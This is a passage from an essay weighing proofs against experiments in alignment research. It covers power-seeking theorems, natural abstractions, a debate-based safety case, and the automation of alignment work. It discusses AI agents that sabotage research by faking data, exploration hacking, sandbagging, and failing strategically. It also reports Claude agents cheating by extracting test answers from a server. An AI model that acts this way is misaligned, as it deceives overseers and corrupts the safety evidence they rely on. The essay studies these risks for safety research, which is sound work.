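Experiments give reasons to doubt both assumptions. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers to most of the other problems, so a simple count predicts that the network will fail on new ones. But networks trained this way do learn to add. Training strongly favours some functions over others, and a count that ignores this can be far off. Counting is therefore a poor way to find out whether trained systems will seek power,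 though this result doesn't show that they won't.

Thorstad cites an experiment that bears on the second assumption. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and neglected the chests. Its behaviour was no longer optimal for the reward used in training, so a theorem about optimal policies for that reward would have led to a wrong prediction.

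### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. Let θ be something a designer can vary, such as the reward function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. They call a decision-making process n-retargetable from A to B if every θ that leads to A has n reassigned versions that lead to B, and no two settings that lead to A share a version. Among all the reassignments of any θ, it follows that

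N(leads to B) ≥ n × N(leads to A).

For Pac-Man, n is 2. The process doesn't need to be intelligent. For example, a process is 5-retargetable if it takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only when the number is 1, but a process that always picks the ghost is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli then applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple and collects treasure. Far more game screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that picked the screen with the highest reward and went there would leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for games, cannot learn to leave the room under any of the rewards they considered, so changing the reward among these can't retarget it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably retargetable. They concluded that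 better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power.

Unlike the earlier theorem, this makes a prediction about training. They argued for it semi-formally, from other researchers' reports on the algorithms, and did not train agents on reassigned rewards. In a small experiment, they could have taken an agent that stays in the first room for a key, swapped the key's reward with that of a sword in another room, retrained the agent and recorded where it went.

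Turner soon became a sharp critic of how people used this work. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the earlier theorems, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected mainly to how the theorems treat reward. In the theorems, the agent searches for the policy that earns the most reward. In real training, reward controls how the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, so a network that earned high rewards in training does not necessarily pursue reward afterward.

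Turner has since said that he wasted thousands of hours on power-seeking proofs because of this confusion. He also rejects similar counting arguments that AI systems will secretly scheme against their developers, and worries that such arguments have influenced policy proposals. He thinks better of the 2022 paper because it does not assume optimal behaviour and so has some chance of applying to real systems.

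In 2023, Krakovna and Kramár tried to bring the theory closer to training by publishing a theorem about trained agents, but Thorstad notes that it concerns avoiding shutdown, which is much less than disempowering humanity. For evidence about actual models, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds. This shows that a model can recognise the problem when somebody describes it, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do.

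### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Someone across the room from a container of gas can predict most of the gas's effects from its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth proposed in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that, as with the gas, the information about a system that matters far away usually fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Wentworth also proposed that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same ones.

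If this is true, an AI's internal model of the world should contain something close to our concept of a diamond or a person, and developers could look for it there. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth presented the idea as part of a plan to understand agency in systems as different as bacteria and financial markets.

One central result is the Telephone theorem, which takes its name from the children's game. A message passes along a chain

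X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …,

where each person hears only the one before. Information about X₀ can be lost along the way but never recovered. Suppose the message contains two bits. Each person flips the first bit with probability 0.1 and copies the second perfectly. The correlation of the first bit with its original value after n people is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.11 after ten people and 0.01 after twenty. The second bit survives however long the chain is. The theorem generalises this example: in the limit, the only information that remains is about quantities that every step conserves.

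The other result extends the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from the 1930s. To estimate the centre and width of a bell curve, a statistician needs only the sum of the data and the sum of their squares, whether there are ten data points or ten million. The classical theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a summary of fixed size is possible only if the distribution has the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ) · T(x)) / Z(θ),

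where θ stands for the unknown parameters, T(x) is the summary, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The classical theorem requires independent data. Wentworth's version allows data points to depend on one another as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. He hoped it would show what mathematical form natural concepts must take.

### The tests announced in 2021

According to the 2021 post, the hypothesis "will need to be tested empirically", but the necessary tools did not exist yet. Wentworth set aside six months to work on them. His progress report, also titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, was mostly about his research process rather than results.

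*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviewed the programme two years after its announcement. Much of the mathematics was still informal, so Lawrence Chan, who advises newcomers to test their ideas early, proved a version of the Telephone theorem, and Leon Lang proved the extension of Koopman–Pitman–Darmois. The reviewers also worried that nobody had yet run a major empirical test, even though the theory had been developed in order to test the hypothesis.

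The review also found that several important claims lacked theoretical support. The hypothesis requires summaries to be small, but the Telephone theorem shows only that whatever information survives is perfectly conserved. If every computer in a chain copies a large file without errors, the "summary" is as large as the original. Wentworth largely agreed. He said that intuitions from physics had led him to treat conserved quantities as usually small, and that this was arguably not true in general. Measuring how much information survives in a few simulated systems might have revealed the gap sooner.

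He defended the informality of his proofs by saying that a theorist who does not yet know the right formal definitions should be only as precise as their current understanding allows. That is a reasonable way to explore, but it makes the theory hard to refute. A reader of a later discussion asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems with different concepts did not.

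### Natural latents

The later theory is more precise. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study hidden variables that an agent might use to explain what it observes. Call the observations X₁ and X₂. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. Either observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

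For example, a dealer secretly chooses one of the four suits at random, draws a card from that suit, puts it back, shuffles and draws again from the same suit. The suit is a natural latent because knowing it makes the two cards independent, and either card reveals it.

Suppose another agent predicts the cards equally well but explains them with a different hidden variable, M, which also makes them independent. Given M, the suits of the two cards are independent but always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so M must determine the suit. We can therefore translate part of the second agent's explanation into "suit", however strange that explanation is. Wentworth and Lorell proved that their conditions are exactly the ones that guarantee such a translation.

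A natural latent does not always exist. The heights of two sisters, X₁ and X₂, are correlated, but no quantity can be determined exactly from each height alone. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips of the same biased coin. Given the bias, the batches are independent, and either batch alone is usually enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03. The theorems allow for such errors, but researchers still have to measure how large they are in a real network.

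### Do different networks learn the same things?

Some evidence for convergence is older than the theory. Turner and colleagues mention that computer vision networks reliably learn to detect edges, and the experiments on belief states found beliefs about the same hidden processes in six public language models. But these six models had similar architectures and training text, so the shared result is limited evidence about minds in general.

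*Natural abstractions*, an entry in a review of alignment research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the programme full-time. Much of the work it lists is theoretical, including Sam Eisenstat's account of concepts as "condensation". It also lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, who compared networks by checking whether they represent the same inputs as similar. The representations of more capable networks matched more closely, even between a network trained on images and one trained on text, though the match was far from complete.

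This supports the general idea of convergence but does not test the theorems. Two networks may both represent photographs of a dog and a wolf as similar, even if neither network has an internal variable that meets the conditions for a natural latent. Their representations may also resemble each other's without resembling people's. One critic of the hypothesis argues that even temperature, the standard example of a natural summary, depends on which details of a gas an observer chooses to ignore.

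### Clarifying concepts and making predictions

Defenders can reply that much of this work was meant to clarify concepts, which a proof can do without an experiment. For example, an older measure of power, called empowerment, is based on how many different observations an agent can bring about within n steps. Turner and colleagues needed only one example environment to show that empowerment can keep changing depending on whether n is odd or even, while their own definition of power settles on one number. Similarly, the argument about the two cards is valid whether or not any AI system resembles the second agent.

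Turner also defended starting with optimal agents, comparing it to studying how a spherical cow rolls downhill before adding realistic details. A commenter replied that the optimal policy in a realistic environment would be impossibly complex and nothing like a learned skill, so the theory modelled a different phenomenon. Turner disagreed at the time but later called this a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose plans by consulting an internal goal, but whether training produces such agents is an empirical question.

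Both programmes also made claims about real systems, which their proofs alone could not support. Turner and colleagues warned that their theorems do not prove superintelligent AI will seek power. But in the same discussion they said the results suggest that deactivating a misbehaving agent might not work, and they conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea of power as a convergent goal but doubts that it predicts much, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The paper considers the idea more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

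The empirical claim about natural abstractions is that the concepts inside trained networks will match ours closely enough to simplify alignment. The theory of natural latents suggests a way to test part of this claim. Researchers could take a variable inside a network that seems to represent a familiar concept, measure how nearly it meets the theory's two conditions, and check whether they can recover it from a second network that makes the same predictions.

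## Resolution and the UK AI Security Institute: organising and automating the work

Turner and Wentworth chose their own problems, and most of the experiments that would have tested their theories were not done. In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that such gaps often arise because researchers struggle to see which problem matters most, so they work on whatever is mathematically appealing or easy to test and neglect the rest. The team responded by writing out the whole argument that an AI system is safe before most of the evidence existed, then handing out the missing pieces.

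### The argument before the evidence

A safety case argues step by step that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A sketch of a safety case has the same structure but relies on results that nobody has yet. The team looks for these gaps, states each one as a problem that a specialist, such as a complexity theorist or a cognitive scientist, can work on without knowing the rest of the argument, and funds people to solve it.

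Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person 5 to 15 days, let it run for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data. To prevent this, developers train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and continue this training during use. They then have to defend four claims.

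| Claim | What needs a proof or calculation | What needs data or expert judgment | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to debate well | models with realistic computing power can play almost optimally | further training brings little improvement | a way to show that the agent has not avoided good strategies |
| 2. Debating well means answering correctly | a debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one | people judge single steps accurately | evidence that small errors do not change the answer |
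| 3. The agent stays accurate during use | a limit on losses while training continues | developers retrain the agent often enough | a method for settings where one error is disastrous |
| 4. Occasional errors cannot cause a disaster | the number of errors to expect | how many bad actions sabotage would take | protection against very subtle sabotage |

For the first claim, a proof can show that good play is possible, and a flat training curve can show that the agent has stopped improving, but the agent may have settled on a poor strategy. It might even avoid trying a good strategy so that training never reinforces it, a behaviour called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. However, they had no reliable method, and their belief that exploration hacking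 is the main danger was "mostly a hunch", so they left that box in their diagram empty.

The second claim is hard to test because nobody can directly check all the answers of an agent more capable than people. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the debate with an imaginary process that follows up every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. A theorist can try to prove that a real debate, which follows only one path, gives nearly the same answers. Whether the imaginary process gives true answers depends on the human judges. Researchers can measure the judges' mistakes by running trial debates in mathematics, where they know the answers, but the results may not carry over to other subjects.

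The other empty box was for stability, the requirement that small errors in the steps do not change the conclusion. UK AISI asked theorists for general ways to convert unstable arguments into stable ones, and asked experimenters to make small changes to debates and see whether the outcomes changed.

The last two claims depend on how much harm one error can do. Suppose the agent makes T decisions, developers retrain it after every k of them, no single decision can cost more than ρ, and the agent still errs in a fraction ε of cases after training. Apart from a constant factor, the limit that Buhl and colleagues propose for the total loss is

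ρk√T + ρεT.

The first term covers losses while training adapts to new situations, and its contribution per decision shrinks as T grows. The second term contributes ρε per decision however long training continues, so the argument works only where ρ is small.

Buhl and colleagues also compare the expected number of errors with the number needed for sabotage. If an agent errs in 1 of every 1,000 actions, a run of 10,000 actions contains ten errors on average. If a convincing fake paper requires 100 bad actions and errors occur independently, sabotage is practically impossible. But an agent that made no errors in nine runs and 100 in the tenth would have the same average. UK AISI recognises this problem and describes the worst case as a model that can strategically control when it fails.

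### Which gaps have filled

UK AISI published prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch relied on, in June 2025, and theorists have since corrected its main proof and simplified it. Experimental results have come more slowly. When Guan and Hou trained small models on the protocol in 2026, the models barely learned to debate. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that current models' accuracy decays after a few turns of back-and-forth reasoning, so experiments on them cannot yet reproduce the long debates in the theory.

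Theorists are also working on the first claim. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Most earlier proofs about debate assumed good players and did not address how training would produce them.

Experimenters can partly get around the limits of today's models. In a "sandwiching" test, a person who lacks some expertise works with an AI, and researchers compare the result with an expert's. In another kind of test, one team trains a model to have a bad goal, and a second team applies an alignment method without knowing what the first team did. Researchers then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. UK AISI warns that sandwiching results may be too optimistic, because tasks that people can supervise may also be unusually easy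 to align.

One reader of the agenda doubted that every gap could become a neat problem. One of the listed gaps was "systematic human error", and describing that in enough detail might be as hard as alignment itself. The team replied that it would assume only that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, then look for a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever errors of that size could change the answer. That is a much smaller problem, but someone still has to decide what fraction to assume, because it can't be derived mathematically.

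### A larger organisation

In 2026, Irving and others from the UK team joined researchers from Timaeus, the group behind much of the work on the local learning coefficient, to found Resolution. It launched as Sequent, but the founders renamed it two weeks later because, Irving explained, a start-up was already using the name. They plan to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and need for computing power. It intends to run small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs.

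Resolution's portfolio includes scalable oversight, learning theory, the mathematics of agency, and "personas", the patterns of related traits in a model's behaviour. Its founders don't expect every area to succeed. Research directors will have considerable freedom within their areas. The founders put the areas in one organisation partly because each may fill gaps in another. For example, a proof that honest debate is the best strategy is useless if training never reaches that strategy, and learning theorists may be able to say when it will. In the UK team's sketch, such a result would be evidence for the first claim.

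The founders hope to prove that, under simplifying assumptions about training, a method becomes safe enough with sufficient data, time or other resources (an asymptotic guarantee). They do not expect to prove that real neural networks are safe, but they would try to move practical training closer to those assumptions. Even if the assumptions never hold exactly, the founders think this could give developers better reasons for confidence than tests alone.

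### Two filters

Resolution places most of its hope in automation. AI systems can produce plausible research much faster than people can judge it, so researchers need ways to discard false progress. Resolution argues that theory and experiment are two different filters, and that using both will let people trust more work done in parallel.

An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which ten are right. Proof attempts reject 90 per cent of the wrong ideas and none of the right ones, leaving ten right and 99 wrong. If experiments independently do the same, only about ten wrong ideas survive, and about half of the remaining ideas are right.

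Now suppose that 60 of the 99 wrong ideas rest on an assumption that the experiment shares. All 60 survive, along with about four of the others, and only one surviving idea in seven is right. In the earlier example of a unit with 10,000 inputs, a theorist who assumed independent weights and an experimenter who used random inputs would both have missed the small shared shift. They needed an experiment designed to break the assumption, and two kinds of evidence help much less if nobody thinks of one.

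Resolution's launch post also says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". That can be true when the question is whether a statement follows from its assumptions. Mathematics, for example, exposed the faulty definition of stability in prover-estimator debate. But when a definition is wrong, one good experiment is more useful than many proofs about it. Resolution partly accepts this, since it expects its own proofs to concern toy settings.

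### Cheap proofs and difficult definitions

Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because proofs can be verified, which gives AI systems a clear training target. He imagines people choosing definitions while AI systems generate conjectures, prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical tests. AI's progress in mathematics supports the part of this plan assigned to AI. Resolution cites the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and AI systems now prove many research-level theorems.

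The Alignment Research Center's search for an exact substitute for its undefined term "mechanistic" shows a risk in the first half. An AI-generated counterexample kept its researchers from building on a false conjecture, but even a proof of the conjecture would not have made the substitute a good one, because some sampling methods also fit the substitute. As proofs become easier to produce, researchers will have many more theorems to choose from and will spend more of their time deciding which ones matter.

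Irving thinks that good definitions may not need deep mathematics. In one toy model he would like to see, a model trained on human text generates more data, is trained on the result, and repeats the process. Theorists could check whether this reproduces known effects such as "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits even when the data seem unrelated to them. If so, they could use the toy model to compare training methods. Experiments could show that such a definition leaves out something important in today's models, but not that it includes everything that will matter in a more capable one.

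### Research that nobody can check yet

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. They evaluate "number-go-up" work by checking whether a measurement improved, and "normal science", which includes mathematics, by using experiments and formal methods. They have to evaluate "conceptual research" by thinking and arguing about it, because neither experiments nor formal methods are available at the time. Einstein's theory of relativity involved a great conceptual advance, but it was not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

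Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating work that people can check, but much less optimistic about automating conceptual research. He classes formalising concepts such as agency, assembling safety cases, and devising alignment methods that nobody can yet test as conceptual. On this view, AI systems could do much of the work on the individual gaps in the UK team's sketch, but deciding whether those four claims are the right ones is conceptual work.

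The boundary between conceptual and empirical research can move. Carlsmith counts the 2018 debate proposal as conceptual research, though it included a small experiment with handwritten digits and researchers have since tested much more of it. He also suggests using automated experiments to improve people's judgment of conceptual work. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. Because these tests have known answers, researchers would still need to decide, partly on conceptual grounds, whether success would carry over to questions about future AI.

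Some evidence comes from the easier end of this range. Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures and measured their success with benchmarks. For deception, Anthropic found that the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But the agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same published technique. Claude could also cheat by extracting the test answers from a remote server and selecting favourable results.

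### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving and his fellow Resolution founder Jacob Pfau, argue that automation could make the problem of judgment worse. If developers train research agents on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test.

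Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share errors. Suppose ten papers support a model's safety and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but it could be one in ten if all the papers depend on the same doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think current methods of scalable oversight don't handle shared errors properly, because they break a question into parts but have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

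This objection applies to the two filters. If copies of one AI choose the definition, write the proof and design the experiment, the experiment may repeat a mistaken assumption in the proof. Resolution plans to have models from different families check one another's work and to have experienced people choose research directions. That should catch some errors, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and people can share an assumption too. Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct test in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI assistance to look for them.

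Their argument assumes that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the research. Carlsmith warns that AI systems secretly pursuing power might sabotage research or withhold good work they could do, which he calls sandbagging. Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even without deliberate sabotage.

By late 2026, Resolution had announced its plans, funding and vacancies but apparently no research results of its own. Irving has said he hopes for results that include a proof or small experiment identifying an obstacle, one training method that overcomes it and another that fails. AI companies could then try to replicate these results on their own models. He would also count finding an obstacle with no known solution as a success, much as complexity theorists value results explaining why whole families of proof techniques cannot settle whether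 P equals NP.

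## What step-by-step checks catch and what they miss

The table compares ten lines of research by how soon someone ran a test that the main claim could realistically have failed. Training very wide networks to confirm a theorem about very wide networks does not count as such a test.

| Case | Formal claim | First serious check | Delay | What the check changed | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
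| Critical exponents | mean-field theory gives β = 1/2 (1873) | measurements of fluids, about 1900 | over 25 years | nothing for decades, then a theory that includes fluctuations | why helium in orbit gave a different exponent from the calculations |
| Spin glasses | all pairs of replicas have equal overlaps (1975) | the entropy at absolute zero, in the same paper | none | Parisi dropped the assumption | whether his solution describes real alloys |
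| Neural tangent kernel | very wide networks train with a fixed kernel (2018) | exact kernels against trained image classifiers (2019) | 1 year | theorists turned to limits in which features change | whether one theory can cover long training runs of large models |
| Model size and data | the best model size grows as C^0.73 (2020) | more than 400 new models, then Chinchilla (2022) | 2 years | the exponent fell to about 0.5 | why the loss follows a power law |
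| Singular learning theory | fit and λ decide which solution is most probable (about 2000) | a toy model with 18 weights (2023) | over 20 years | confirmed a switch in Bayesian learning that gradient descent did not make | the same kind of prediction in a large language model |
| Belief states | transformers store beliefs in a form that a linear map can recover (2024) | the Mess3 network, in the same paper | none | gave a conjecture its first support | ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states |
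| Debate | optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE (2018) | human debates about physics (2019) | 1 year | theorists replaced the assumption of optimal play | long arguments between capable trained debaters |
| Mechanistic estimation | cumulants can replace sampling (2022) | a comparison with sampling (2026) | 4 years | ARC corrected its algorithm | trained networks |
| Power-seeking | most reward functions favour keeping options open (2019) | none on agents retrained with reassigned rewards | 7 years so far | – | whether training produces agents that seek power |
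| Natural abstractions | different minds form the same summaries (2021) | none of the theory's conditions in a trained network | 5 years so far | – | whether networks contain natural latents |

Most of these checks showed that an assumption was false or that a correct theorem covered fewer systems than people had hoped. None found an invalid proof. An early check did not guarantee an early correction. Parisi repaired the spin glass solution within four years, but physicists had measurements that disagreed with the exponent 1/2 for about seventy years before they could explain them.

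The comparison doesn't prove that early checks caused the difference, because the cases with short delays were also among the easiest to test. Individual cases provide better evidence. ARC corrected its algorithm only when it tried to beat sampling. Debate theorists already doubted the assumption of optimal play, but they replaced it only after people had exploited it in real arguments.

### A tower of ten steps

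An invented calculation shows how much checking could help. Suppose a theory has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent and one false step ruins the conclusion, the whole theory is right with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Now suppose the researchers check every step before building on it. Their check catches 80 per cent of false steps and never rejects a correct one. When a step fails, they try again, with the same 90 per cent chance of getting it right, and check the new version too. A step that passes is right with probability

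0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.978,

so all ten are right with probability 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

Researchers could instead build all ten steps, test only the finished theory, and start again if it fails. If that test catches 80 per cent of faulty theories, a theory that passes is right with probability 0.73. That is not much lower than the 0.80 achieved by checking each step, but testing only at the end takes about 21 attempted steps on average instead of 11. In this example, the main benefit of checking each step is that researchers waste less work building on earlier mistakes.

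All of this assumes that the checks bear on the target system. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that none of them does, in which case passing them is worth nothing. The probability becomes

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.35 ≈ 0.67.

More thorough checks of the same kind can only partly make up for this. Even if they caught every false step, the probability would rise only to 0.80, the same as with the original checks if they were certain to bear on the target.

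The least realistic assumption is independence. If all ten steps depend on one doubtful idea and are otherwise sound, the theory is right with probability 0.9 before any checks, but a check that relies on the same idea will not catch the error. The calculation also overstates the risk, because a theory can contain a false step without all its conclusions being wrong. For example, mean-field theory neglects fluctuations and still gives the right exponents above four dimensions.

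### How a passed test can mislead

Researchers often test a theory under the conditions that its theorem assumes. Linearized networks, for example, matched real ones closely at the small learning rates that the theorem requires. The philosopher Richard Dawid's term "viable" is useful for describing such results. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) calls a theory viable in a given regime if it agrees with all the data that anyone could collect there, such as all particle collisions up to a certain energy. A theory can therefore be viable in one regime and fail in the next.

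A test can also be too weak to detect the problem. If a network misbehaves on one input in 1,000, a test of 500 random inputs will miss the fault 61 per cent of the time. With 3,000 inputs, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Researchers can do this calculation before the experiment, and they would often find that a pass would mean little. The 2026 experiment with ultracold helium atoms, for example, was far too imprecise to settle the disagreement over helium in orbit.

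Even a strong result may not have the cause researchers suppose. For example, a linear map recovered beliefs from untrained transformers nearly as well as from trained ones. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test on something that lacks the supposed cause and seeing whether the result persists.

The remaining danger is that theorists adjust the theory after seeing the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates this with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person records 99 coin flips as they happen, then predicts that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 flips in advance, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction about the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 fair flips correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person probably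 has a method.

Philosophers disagree about whether prediction has any special value in itself. John Maynard Keynes thought it did not. In his view, people usually propose a theory in advance because they already have other reasons to believe it, and those reasons give it the extra support. Colin Howson pointed out that a theory fitted to existing data can also be well supported. If we draw many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 30 per cent are black, the data strongly support the claim that about 30 per cent of the urn's tickets are black, even though we chose that number to fit them. This works because we already know how the tickets are drawn and have only one number to estimate. A theorist who can change the form of an equation as well as its constants can much more easily fit a result by accident.

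The problem is especially relevant to alternating proof and experiment, because researchers keep revising their theory in response to tests. Even Einstein's success with the orbit of Mercury is a mixed case. According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Elie Zahar cited the orbit as evidence for general relativity that Einstein had not used in constructing the theory. But *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that Einstein tested his theory against the orbit while developing it, so he could have used it to reject drafts even if he did not build it into his equations.

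A revised theory therefore needs a new test. Gao and colleagues, for example, tested their formula for over-optimisation on far larger samples than those they had used to choose it.

### What a failed test leaves open

Failed tests are also hard to interpret. Early in the twentieth century, Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone. Newton proposed that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with assumptions about how matter attracts them, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite.

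The physicist François Arago, who had suggested the experiment, seems to have thought such a result would rule out projectiles for good. According to Duhem, it showed only that something in Newton's whole system was wrong, and "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". Duhem believed physicists could have saved the projectiles by changing other assumptions, if they had thought it worth the trouble.

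Duhem extended the argument to instruments, since nobody can interpret a reading without a theory of how the instrument works. Physicists still don't know whether the thermometer calibration explains the disagreement over helium in orbit. Similarly, a surprising estimate of the local learning coefficient may come from a fault in the sampler rather than a property of the network.

Researchers who study neural networks can often examine parts of a system separately, as a watchmaker does with a watch. Porian and colleagues, for example, traced the causes of the disagreement over model size by changing the training set-up in stages. Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole patient.

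Checking each step makes an error easier to find, but assuming that the error is in the newest step is risky. If nine steps of the earlier ten-step theory have passed their checks and a test of the whole theory then fails, the tenth step, which has not been checked separately, is false with probability 0.38. The probability that at least one of the nine checked steps is false is 0.69, because each still has a small chance of being false.

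### Proof as the experiment of mathematics

Mathematicians also argued about unchecked theory in the 1990s, when string theorists, who try to explain all the forces of nature in terms of tiny vibrating strings, were producing striking mathematical claims without proofs. In *Theoretical mathematics*, Jaffe and Quinn (1993) argued that proof, like experiment in the natural sciences, corrects speculation and often turns up something unexpected. They thought string theorists had lost contact with experimental physics and that mathematicians had taken over the role of experimenters.

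Jaffe and Quinn feared that too much speculation would make the mathematical literature unreliable and mislead students. They also said that an unproved claim can stop work on a subject, because if a famous mathematician announces a theorem and takes full credit, nobody else gains much by filling in the details. Kolmogorov announced a major result on the stability of orbits in 1954, but complete proofs came only from Arnold in 1959 and Moser in 1962. Dehn published a faulty proof of a lemma in 1910, and nobody proved the lemma until 1957, though Jaffe and Quinn considered an honest mistake of this kind less harmful. They proposed that authors label speculation as conjecture and leave a major share of the credit for whoever proves it.

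One of their examples of a claim that blocked progress was William Thurston's theorem about the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. Thurston replied in 1994, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, that he had a complete proof and had checked it against independent information. But the proof drew on many areas of mathematics, and few topologists knew enough of them to follow it. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, and readers told him that their seminars had spent weeks working out the details of single passages.

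Thurston also described a case where published proofs had done harm. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He published the most important ones in the usual formal style, and within a few years most people had left the subject. Mathematicians told one another that he was "cleaning it out", though he thought many good questions remained. He concluded that mathematicians should measure progress by how much people understand, not by the number of theorems proved.

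*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending his own work. That is a reason to be cautious about his account of the theorem, though his story about foliations hardly flatters him. He did not want weaker standards of proof. He thought mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and that they are better at noticing a weak point in an argument than at checking it line by line. If so, a proof that nobody understands lacks an important check, even if a computer has verified every line.

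Other replies were mixed. Atiyah (1994), in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed that mathematicians should separate proofs from heuristic arguments but found the original paper's tone "too authoritarian". The physicist Daniel Friedan (1994), in *Response to Jaffe and Quinn*, thought the paper misrepresented how experiment relates to theory. He paraphrased Enrico Fermi, who called an experiment a discovery if it found something unexpected and a measurement if it found what everyone expected. By that standard, an experimenter who only tests the latest theorem may make few discoveries. The obfuscated arguments in debate, by contrast, came to light because people were free to try any trick they could think of.

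### String theory without data

Twenty years later, physicists were arguing about whether a theory can earn trust without any experiments. In a 2013 book, Dawid had described three reasons why string theorists believe their theory:

- Nobody has found a good alternative that unifies all the forces.
- The theory explains things that it was not designed to explain, such as the entropy of black holes.
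- Earlier theories with no known alternatives later passed experimental tests.

Dawid called this "non-empirical confirmation", using "confirmation" as Bayesian philosophers do, for any evidence that makes a theory more probable.

Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, saw this as an attempt to lower the standards of science. They pointed out that physicists can't know whether they have missed alternatives. String theory predicts partner particles that the Large Hadron Collider had not found, but its supporters could always say the particles were too heavy for the collider to produce. Ellis and Silk wanted supporters of any theory to say what evidence would persuade them to abandon it.

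Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, accepted that physicists have always used non-empirical arguments to choose what to work on, but objected to treating them as a substitute for tests. The claim that a theory has no alternative always depends on assumptions, and supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, make the same claim about their own theory. Rovelli also listed failed predictions by string theorists, including a negative cosmological constant and black holes at CERN.

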